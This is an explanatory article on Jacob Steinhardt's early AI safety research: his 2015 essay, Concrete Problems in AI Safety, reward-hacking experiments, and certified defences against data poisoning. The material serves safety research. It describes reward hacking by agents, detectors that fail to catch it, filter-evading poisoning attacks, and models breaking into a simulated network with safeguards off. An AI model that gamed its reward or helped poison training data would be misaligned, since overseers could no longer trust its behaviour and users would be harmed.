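# Jacob Steinhardt's AI safety work before Berkeley, including Concrete Problems in AI Safety

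## What did Steinhardt think AI safety needed before he had a research group?

Jacob Steinhardt is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies how to make machine-learning systems reliable. These are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of his work is in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm, by accident or through misuse, and how to prevent it. In 2016, while still a doctoral student, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential list of research problems for the field, with five others. Around the same time, he worked on proofs that a learning system can withstand deliberate attack.

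Steinhardt took his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang. As a student he also advised the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, part time. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined its head, Holden Karnofsky, and another adviser, Dario Amodei, in a 2013 meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about MIRI's strategy. He finished his thesis, *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*, in 2018. On his Stanford web page, he wrote that he would spend some time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, then take a post in Berkeley's statistics department in autumn 2019.

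### The essay of June 2015

Steinhardt set out his view of AI risk in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), an essay for other researchers. He asked whether AI deserves the engineering care that people give to bridges, and whether it deserves precautions beyond that. He answered yes to the first question, even for the short term, and a tentative yes to the second for the long term, though he expected AI to do humanity more good than harm. Some colleagues thought the discussion premature. He replied that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arrive in the medium term, and that work on them would often make existing systems more usable too.

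When he wrote about bridges, Steinhardt criticized machine learning's methods, not its researchers. He granted that the researchers wrote good software, but he thought they lacked a way to engineer the statistical models that software produces. A model's behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that an algorithm has fitted to data. He had four complaints about such models.

1. **Opaque.** With hundreds of thousands of parameters, a model gives little clue to how it reached a prediction. Practitioners worked backwards from each mistake to the inputs that had most influenced it, which took a lot of labour even for a narrow system.
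2. **Monolithic.** A programmer can usually replace one part of an ordinary program and leave the rest alone. Learned models have no such seams. If one model feeds another, the second has adapted to the exact outputs of the first, and a change to either can upset both.
3. **Fragile.** Performance can collapse under distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Steinhardt's example came from Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu, who had studied a classifier that picks out names in text. It was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same, so its errors rose from 8 in 100 to 42.
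4. **Poorly understood.** Opacity concerns what is going on inside a model now. This complaint concerns predicting where the model will work tomorrow. Theory covered new data from the same source as the training data, and offered little of practical use beyond that.

Steinhardt applied a stricter test to the second question, counting only harms that could reach a large fraction of the world's people. He reasoned that a system that hurts a few people creates a legal liability but perhaps does not justify a major effort. He saw several ways AI could cause harm on the larger scale. Small groups could use it for cyber-attacks, and terrorists or governments could build cheap autonomous weapons out of small drones. A powerful system could pursue too narrow a goal and damage everything the goal left out. Automation could destroy jobs faster than governments could respond. Opaque systems could take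 over functions of government or the economy until people could no longer meaningfully intervene.

He thought each of these risks was unlikely, but had two reasons for acting anyway. The first is that at least one of them is more likely to happen than any particular one. For example, if there were five independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. The second is that so many plausible risks may point to a common cause that makes AI dangerous in general. This reason seems weaker, because a handful of plausible stories may only show that people are good at inventing them.

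The cyber-attack scenario has since gained the most support. Steinhardt had argued that AI would be very hard to control because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no special raw material. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he added the example of hackers who seize a fleet of self-driving cars and use an AI to give each car its own orders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

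AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory have been milder. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more of them since September 2026. The agency attributed their speed and low cost largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. That is close to Steinhardt's point about control. But nobody has yet turned a nation's cars into weapons, and the attackers in Martin's report were exploiting old weaknesses.

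### Why values are harder to learn than facts

Steinhardt also gave reasons to expect AI to be harder to control than other engineered things. A system that acts like an agent has a far larger space of possible actions than a bridge, so intuitions about how it will pursue a goal may fail. Its abilities may change too quickly for trial and error. It will also work in an open-ended domain. Engineers can capture a bridge's few tasks, chiefly staying up, in properties such as tensile strength, but nobody has a short list of properties that would make a general AI safe.

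His remaining reason was that more data improves a system's capabilities almost automatically, but its values improve only if someone corrects them. When a system has learned a false fact, its predictions fail, and it can learn from those failures. But a system with the wrong goal may still predict everything correctly, so its experience may never reveal the mistake. People are also bad at supplying the correction, because they misjudge what they value, often act against it, and change their values over time. Steinhardt called this a weakly supervised problem, meaning that the training data give only indirect or faulty evidence of the right answer. He thought the gap between facts and values was fundamental, not a product of the methods used in 2015.

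Steinhardt's argument was close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Steinhardt rejected the strongest form of that thesis, but his worry requires only that good values be harder to learn than true beliefs.

Some of this is out of date. In 2015 designers wrote nearly all goals by hand, and the one exception Steinhardt named was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. Developers now routinely train language models on human judgements of their answers, so the models do learn something like values from data. But the asymmetry remains, because human ratings are the kind of weak supervision he described, and a model that has learned to please its raters instead of helping them can still predict the world well.

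From these arguments Steinhardt drew five directions for research that could begin at once:

- **Value learning:** algorithms that learn goals, so that nobody has to write them by hand.
- **Weakly supervised learning:** methods that provably recover what nobody observes directly, under assumptions people understand.
- **Formal specification and verification:** stating mathematically what a system should do, then proving that it does it.
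- **Transparency:** techniques that make a system's reasoning legible, above all where it reaches a decision through a long series of steps.
- **Strategic assessment and planning:** studies of particular risks, forecasts of effects such as unemployment, and policies to meet them.

MIRI had already proposed a different programme, in which it worked on problems that remain even in simplified settings, such as with unlimited computing power, and hoped to generalise later. Steinhardt called MIRI's agenda a big step in the right direction without endorsing it. His own list started from flaws in systems people were already building.

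### Contracts, threat models and certificates

Few people worked on these problems, even though they were open to research. Karnofsky had discussed the state of machine learning that spring with Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, who would all later co-write *Concrete Problems*. Open Philanthropy's notes from the discussion, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), offer part of an explanation. Most research aimed at accuracy, and much less went to transparency or calibration. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so when it is 70% confident, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Calibration is harder to work on because it is a property of a whole set of predictions, while researchers can score accuracy one prediction at a time.

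Steinhardt also blamed the way the field published. A doctoral student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, or three a year, which favoured quick work on existing data. The two main conferences used software to match papers to reviewers, and the reviewer was often the person who had written the latest related paper, so authors wrote defensively and proposed only small advances. Papers had to show one algorithm beating another, yet the comparisons often meant little because researchers computed the scores in different ways. He returned to the subject with Zachary Lipton in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*.

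The August conversation, with Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, covered the third direction on Steinhardt's list, formal verification, which means proving that an algorithm meets a stated requirement, or contract. As Open Philanthropy recorded his view, computer scientists could verify only narrow, low-level contracts, such as that a program never reads data marked as out of bounds or that a number stays within a range. They had no mathematics for stating a complicated contract about the real world. In the June essay's example, a program may transcribe speech almost perfectly, but nobody knows how to write "transcribes speech correctly" in a formal language, so nobody can start to prove that the program does it.

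Even the simple contracts can fail without anyone breaking their stated rules. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns a secret from something the contract leaves out, such as how long a computation takes. The more a system interacts with the outside world, the more there is to leave out. Steinhardt considered the problem under-researched and thought others would take it up if someone first supplied better tools.

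A lift illustrates how the main terms of his later work fit together. A *contract* is a stated condition under which a component is guaranteed to behave in a stated way. The lift's contract might guarantee that it stops level with every floor when its load is under 600 kilograms. A *threat model* is a precise statement of what an attacker can and cannot change. For example, a vandal in the shaft can cut any one of four cables but cannot touch the brakes. A *certificate* is a proved upper bound on the harm that any attack within the threat model can do, such as a proof that the car drops at most ten centimetres whichever cable the vandal cuts. This proof gives more assurance than a test of the cable that vandals usually choose, but it guarantees nothing if a vandal reaches the brakes.

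The three research directions on Steinhardt's Stanford page reflect these ideas. The first was "provably secure machine learning", which he wanted to hold "against all attacks under a meaningful and well-defined threat model". The second, "machine learning with contracts", would let people reason about a model without knowing which dataset it was trained on. One attempt at this was his 2016 paper with Liang, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. They estimated a model's error on new, unlabelled data, even data very unlike the training set, provided that certain independence relations within the data still held, which was the condition in the contract. The third, "uncertainty-aware approximate inference", dealt with algorithms that run short of computing time and report a poor answer with high confidence. Steinhardt wanted them to report lower confidence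 in such cases.

Security offered a way around the difficulty he had described to Muehlhauser. A researcher can protect a spam filter from an attacker who tampers with its training data without formally defining spam, by stating how many messages the attacker can add and then bounding the damage. Steinhardt's thesis took this approach. Its weakness is that the bound is "meaningful" only if real attackers stay within the threat model, and they may not.

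### Transparency and forecasting at Berkeley

Transparency is not among the research directions listed on his Stanford page, but it became a large part of his work at Berkeley. He co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) with Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and others (listed in ML Anthology, *Steinhardt, Jacob*). The paper traced the parts of GPT-2 Small, a small language model, that determine which person in a sentence is the indirect object.

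FAR.AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* summarises the "tuned lens", a method introduced in March 2023. A language model develops its prediction of the next word over a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple transformation that turns the layer's internal numbers into a guess at that word, so that they could watch the prediction form. The method worked on models of up to 20 billion parameters and was more reliable than an older one, the logit lens. The essay had described models with hundreds of thousands of parameters as opaque. The tuned lens shows a model's tentative prediction at each layer, but not why the model makes it.

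That year he won a fellowship to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. In October 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory with much the same purpose, and became its chief executive. The earliest work listed in Transluce's *Research*, from that month, automatically describes single neurons. A November 2025 report found that a small share of individual neurons accounts for a language model's circuits, the parts that together produce a behaviour. Transluce also evaluates AI companies' models, so its funding matters. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, personal donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI made up 38% of its revenue in 2025. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and gives no funder editorial control.

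Work on strategic assessment had started earlier. In the spring of 2015, the group around Karnofsky had suggested that economists and machine-learning researchers could forecast, fairly cheaply, which jobs AI would automate. Steinhardt later co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with many others. In 2021 his Berkeley group commissioned professional forecasts on six questions about AI progress. A year later he concluded, in a passage quoted on the *Jacob Steinhardt* page of an Astral Codex Ten wiki, that the forecasters had expected too little progress on capabilities and too much on robustness. Six questions over one year are a small sample, but the shortfall was in robustness, which the essay had raised when it complained that models were fragile.

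## What did Concrete Problems in AI Safety propose, and how has it held up?

Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 22 June 2016, a year after Steinhardt's essay. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team, wrote it with Steinhardt, who was at Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper is about how to prevent accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

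Public discussion of such accidents had mostly been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this scenario was unnecessary for discussing accidents and invited vague speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could start studying experimentally with the systems of 2016. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the problems minor at the time but important for future systems. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded Amodei's account of the gap the paper was meant to fill. The machine-learning literature on accidents was scattered and tied to particular applications, while writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with AI smarter than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but wanted to stay with systems that people were building or soon would be.

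Concrete Problems in AI Safety mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
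| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision, because its reward is for seeing no mess |
| The objective is right but costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because it cannot ask people about every object |
| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Distributional shift | Use methods from an office that are dangerous on a factory floor |

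Concrete Problems in AI Safety gave possible remedies and a first experiment for each problem. For side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. For scalable oversight, the paper suggested hiding the reward in 90% of practice runs and testing whether an agent still learns almost as fast. For safe exploration, it suggested letting an agent experiment only where someone can undo its worst mistake, as with a small drone flying high above the ground.

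### Reward hacking

Some reward hacking exploits a plain bug in the program, but Amodei and colleagues argued that careful programming would not be enough to prevent it, because several general causes make good objectives hard to write. One cause is that an agent is usually rewarded for what it observes, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could turn off its camera. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure of success stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. For example, bleach use may track how well a robot cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Concrete Problems in AI Safety also described a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC.

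One proposed remedy was to make the reward function an agent too. An ordinary reward function is fixed, so the robot can keep looking for weak points in it throughout training. A reward agent would search for situations that the robot rates highly and a person would rate low. But the reward agent has to be more powerful than the robot, in a sense that the paper called "somewhat subtle" and did not explain. If the robot finds a trick that gets past both the reward agent and the person, it still collects the reward.

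### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is most dangerous when the model gives no sign of it. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and saw them do very badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for models that often do well on new data and give a warning when they do not.

A standard remedy is to reweight the training data. Suppose 98% of a robot's training examples show hard floor and 2% show carpet, but the robot will work in a building with equal amounts of each. Each carpet example gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25, and each hard-floor example a weight of 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51. The weighted average of the robot's errors then estimates its error in the new building. But with 1,000 training examples, only 20 show carpet, and those 20 carry half the total weight, so a few unusual ones can make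 the estimate badly wrong. If the training data contain no carpet, reweighting cannot help.

Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Nobody can test this assumption without labelled data from the new building, so the method can fail without anyone noticing, which was the paper's main safety concern about it. Concrete Problems in AI Safety also discussed models that make assumptions about only some aspects of the data, drawing on Steinhardt's own research.

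### What came from Steinhardt

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not divide credit among its authors, but it acknowledges that informal writings by two of them, Steinhardt's 2015 essay and Christiano's blog *AI Control*, inspired parts of it. It also cites three of Steinhardt's technical papers. His work with Percy Liang on estimating error without labels appears under distributional shift. A 2012 paper with Russ Tedrake on verifying the behaviour of systems subject to random disturbances appears under safe exploration. A 2016 paper with Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar on unreliable and dishonest crowd workers appears in a list of related work on security.

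Concrete Problems in AI Safety ends its discussion of distributional shift by recommending "machine learning with contracts", a phrase Steinhardt also used on his Stanford page. The authors wrote that most machine-learning systems come with a very brittle contract, because they are sure to work only if the training data and the data in use have the same distribution. That is hard to check and rarely true. The paper attributes this perspective only to "some of the authors". The idea did not start with Steinhardt, as he and Liang credited the challenge to a 2015 talk by the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou.

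### Estimating error without labels

Researchers usually measure a model's error by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but a new setting may have no labels. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate the error without them. The method requires an input that splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the label. For example, among images of the digit 4, one view must carry no information about the other two.

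For example, suppose three predictors each answer yes (+1) or no (−1). Each is as accurate on one class as on the other, and their errors are independent given the label. For each predictor, let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that *a* is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect predictor. The correlation of two predictors here is the average product of their answers, which equals how often they agree minus how often they disagree.

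Each answer is the true label multiplied by +1 if the predictor is right and by −1 if it is wrong. Multiplying two answers multiplies the label by itself, which always gives 1, so the product depends only on whether each predictor was right. Since their errors are independent, the correlation is the product of their *a*'s.

Suppose that the measured correlations are:

- *a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48
- *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.42
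- *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.56

Multiplying the top two and dividing by the third gives *a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so *a*₁ = 0.6, which in turn gives *a*₂ = 0.8 and *a*₃ = 0.7. The accuracies are therefore 80%, 90% and 85%, calculated without using any labels. Two predictors would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

The equations have a second solution, in which all three *a*'s are negative and the accuracies are 20%, 10% and 15%. Agreement alone cannot rule it out. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of a test in which someone has swapped the meanings of 0 and 1, a change no one can detect from unlabelled data. Their method picks the more favourable solution, so it is correct only if the model is already better aligned with the true labels than with swapped ones.

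Correlated errors do more damage. Suppose all three predictors are 70% accurate, so that each *a* is 0.4 and independent errors would give correlations of 0.16. Now suppose they all make the same guess on a random half of the inputs, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed data. The correlations rise to 0.58, and the method gives an accuracy of about 88% because it counts shared error as evidence of skill. The three correlations alone are not enough to detect this overestimate.

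The full method handles any number of classes, and losses that depend on a model's confidence. The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, but does not depend on the model's number of parameters. Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then altered the brightness to create a distributional shift. The estimates stayed accurate as the shift grew.

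However, they had built the images to make the three views independent, so the experiment tested the algorithm but not the assumption of independence. They called that assumption the most restrictive part of their work and left open whether the method could tolerate some dependence between views. The contract is weaker than requiring identical distributions, but a user still has to find three independent views, which real data seldom provide.

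### Accidents outside the code

The best-developed objection to the list is that real accidents often have social and institutional causes that it leaves out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. Their example of unsafe exploration was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much.

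For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe used the example of an IBM cancer adviser on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. The hospital's doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe discussed the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' viewing records. They also counted harms from building AI, such as poorly paid data labelling and energy use. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of AI risks.

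The best reply is that Amodei and colleagues narrowed their subject on purpose, listing privacy, fairness, security and policy as separate topics that also needed urgent work. The crashes also had technical causes. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. With better perception, the cars would have relied less on inattentive drivers to catch their errors.

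That reply is convincing for the crashes but less so for Netflix, where the harm came from a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. If a company knowingly accepts such a harm, it is not an accident in the paper's sense, and a better objective function will not prevent it. But a few hand-picked cases cannot show how often institutions are mainly to blame, and Raji and Dobbe did not examine reward hacking or distributional shift. Their evidence supports adding to the list more than replacing it.

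### A revised list at Berkeley

Steinhardt and Schulman had already helped revise the list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) grouped the open problems under four headings that follow the stages of dealing with a hazard rather than the stages of design.

- **Robustness** means withstanding hazards. It takes in distributional shift, with an emphasis on rare and extreme events, and adds deliberate attacks, which the 2016 paper had left to security research.
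- **Monitoring** means spotting hazards. Most of it is new as a heading, including the search for hidden "backdoors" that an attacker has planted in a model and for abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow.
- **Alignment** covers reward hacking, under the name "proxy gaming", and side effects. It adds the problem of working out which human values to aim for.
- **Systemic safety**, which the body of the paper calls "External Safety", means using machine learning to make the surroundings safer, for instance by finding flaws in software or helping leaders to forecast events.

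Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had their own headings. The fourth heading and a passage on commercial pressure partly address Raji and Dobbe's concern. The passage cites Boeing, whose shortcuts on the 737 MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance integral to safety but kept to technical research because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. They also called the severity of automated cyber-attacks speculative. The AI Security Institute's 2026 tests make it less speculative, although they used a simulated network with no active defenders.

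In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Steinhardt lists both papers as position papers on research agendas for AI safety, along with "AI Alignment Research Overview", which he wrote between the two. The profile lists reward hacking, interpretability and forecasting among his current projects.

### Does reward hacking get worse as agents improve?

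Amodei and colleagues had predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested part of this prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each a plausible but flawed substitute for a "true" reward that they also defined. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the proxies, then scored the agents on the true rewards. The largest networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation.

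In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five the drop was sudden, which the researchers called a phase transition. One of these cases involved cars joining a motorway, where the aim was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop those cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average journey.

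In most cases, the proxy reward was strongly correlated with the true reward, even in agents that later hacked the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it means that checking a proxy against the true aim in ordinary conditions offers little protection against reward hacking.

But two of the five cases are disputable. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward also counted political cost. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer the proxy. The three traffic cases are clearer, but they all come from one simulator.

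Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 88.9%, on a traffic task, but the detectors that achieved it scored 45.2% and 59.5% on the COVID-19 task. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. The figures are uncertain because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but none of the detectors was reliable.

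Neither reward hacking nor scalable oversight has a general solution in 2026, and both problems now arise together in training language models. People rate a sample of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. *Concrete Problems* had suggested learning a reward in this way to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. But the learned reward is itself a proxy for human judgment. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 study, co-written by Amodei and Christiano, of a model that summarised text. When the researchers optimised the model too hard against the learned reward, people judged its summaries to be worse.

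## Can a learner be guaranteed to withstand poisoned training data?

*Concrete Problems* left deliberate attacks to security research, but Steinhardt was already working on one kind, data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples to damage the model that learns from them. Many systems learn from what their users send in, so an attacker may only need to create a user account.

By 2017 researchers had published several attacks and defences. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang looked for a guarantee that would also cover attacks nobody had invented yet.

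### Deriving the certificate

The attacker adds a number of poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the clean ones, so with 1,000 clean emails and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 30. The defender discards every point that a filter marks as an outlier, then fits the model with the lowest average loss on the remaining points. The loss measures how badly a model does on an example. The bound follows in four steps.

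1. On a large dataset, a model's average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. It is therefore enough to bound the clean loss.
2. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss is at most the clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the poisoned points.
3. Training minimises that sum. For the model the defender ends up with, the sum is therefore no larger than for any other model.
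4. For any other model, the average loss on the poisoned points is at most its largest loss on any point that could pass the filter.

Putting these together:

worst-case loss ≤ minimum over models of (average clean loss + ε × largest loss on any point that passes the filter)

The attacker's choice of points does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound covers every choice. Any model gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the model that gives the lowest one. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes. With ε = 0.03, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. The experiments used a loss that is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so a bound of 0.11 would also limit the error rate to 11%.

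The argument assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict loss on new data (step 1). Step 3 also ignores the fact that a filter removes some clean points, so the argument must assume that outliers among the clean points have little effect on the model. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang therefore called their bounds approximate.

The calculation also produces an attack. To find the lowest bound, a computer repeatedly finds the passing point on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to do better on that point and the clean data together. The points it collects form a candidate set of poisoned points. For the linear classifiers in the paper, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can force, so these points bring the combined loss close to its bound. If the measured damage is also close to the bound, the defender knows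 that the bound is not needlessly pessimistic. Sometimes the damage is not close, because the combined loss includes the loss on the poisoned points. An attack can raise that loss with points the model gets wrong, while the model still does well on clean data.

### What the experiments found

Two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish), resisted attack. A dataset of IMDB film reviews was much more vulnerable. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate in judging whether a review was favourable rose from 12% to 23%, even with a filter. The reviews have 89,527 features, mostly word counts, compared with 784 for the digits.

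The good results for images depended on a filter that used the true centre of each class. A real defender has to estimate those centres from data that already contain the poison. When Steinhardt, Koh and Liang computed the filter from the poisoned data, an attack with ε = 0.3 raised the error from close to 1% on clean data to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

One part of the filter drew a line between the two class centres and discarded points that lay too far along it. If the centres are 4 units apart and the poison pushes one 3 units sideways, the line turns by about 37 degrees. The filter then measures distance in the wrong direction and can let through points it would have discarded.

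An attack that poisons 30% of the data is large. A follow-up by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, allowed at most 3% poison and tested five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class. The new attacks got past all five. On Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails where 3% is about 124 messages, they raised the error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, they raised it from 12% to 29%.

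None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could do this, so filters that had looked safe had only been tested against weak attacks. The 2017 attack also did badly, and even an improved version reached only 10% error on Enron against a filter that discards points with high loss. Contrary to some common intuitions, the follow-up also found that poisoned points need not look unusual individually, that the finished model may fit them well, and that regularisation, which limits how far any one example can pull a model, sometimes made the model more vulnerable.

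These attackers knew the clean data, the defender's training method and the test set, which few real attackers would. Koh and colleagues gave them this knowledge because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns more.

### Why dimension matters

Estimating an average is the simplest example of why high-dimensional data are hard to protect. Suppose the true mean is zero, a filter discards every point farther than *r* from it, and ε is the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones. The attacker does the most damage by placing all the poisoned points at distance *r* in the same direction, which shifts the estimate by ε*r*/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.03 and *r* = 10, the shift is 0.3/1.03, or about 0.29.

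Now suppose that each point consists of 10,000 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary point differs from the mean by about 1 in every measurement, so its distance from the mean is about √10,000 = 100. A filter with *r* = 10 would discard practically all the clean data, so the radius has to be about 100, and the shift grows to 2.9. By adding only 3%, the attacker has moved the estimate almost three standard deviations from the truth, farther than nearly all the clean points lie in that direction.

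A tighter filter cannot solve this, because the honest points are that far out themselves. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) replaced the condition on single points with a condition on groups. A set of points is resilient if the mean of every large subset is close to the mean of the whole set. More precisely, it is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within σ of μ.

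The defender finds any resilient group as large as the clean set and reports its mean. Suppose there are 1,000 clean points and 30 poisoned ones, and the clean set is (σ, 0.03)-resilient. At least one suitable group exists, since the clean set itself qualifies. The defender may find a different group of 1,000, but at most 30 of its points can be poisoned, so it shares at least 970 points with the clean set. The shared points make up at least 97% of each group, and both groups are resilient, so the mean of the shared points is within σ of both the true mean and the reported mean. The reported mean is therefore within 2σ of the true mean.

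This argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If the clean points have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, removing 3% of them can move their mean by at most √(0.03/0.97), or about 0.18. The error is then at most about 0.35, whether the data has one dimension or 10,000. The defender does need more data as the number of dimensions grows, because a small sample from a resilient distribution may not be resilient itself.

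Finding the group is the hard part, because a defender cannot try all of the more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 1,000 points out of 1,030. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that, for ordinary distance and some other measures, every sufficiently resilient set contains a large core whose variance is bounded in every direction. A computer can check variance quickly. In the example above, the poison raises the variance in the direction of the attack from 1 to about 284. A standard matrix calculation finds that direction, and the defender can then remove the points far out along it.

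### Mostly bad data, and whole models

These arguments require most of the data points to be clean. If the attacker controls half the data, the poison can be a shifted copy of the clean set, and nobody can tell which half is real. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed that even when most of the data are bad, a learner can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A small amount of trusted data is then enough to choose from the list. Steinhardt had earlier proved a similar result for dishonest crowd workers.

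*Sever* (2018), by Ilias Diakonikolas, Steinhardt and four others, extended the variance idea from averages to whole models. Each training example pulls a model's parameters in some direction, and training follows the average pull. Sever fits a model, finds the direction in which the pulls vary most, removes the examples that pull hardest along it, and fits the model again. With 1% of a spam dataset corrupted, Sever's error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. This was still more than double the 3% error on clean data.

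Steinhardt's thesis brought this line of work together. Its subtitle, *Information Theory and Algorithms*, refers to the two halves of the problem: what can be learned from corrupted data with unlimited computing time, and what can be learned in a reasonable time.

### Certificates that count examples

Later certificates mostly dropped both the outlier filter and the bound on average loss, and instead guarantee individual predictions. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) described a defence against attackers who change labels. The defender trains many classifiers, each on labels with random flips, and takes a vote. Because the labels are already noisy, a few more flips by an attacker make little difference, so the defender can calculate how many flips a clear majority is guaranteed to withstand.

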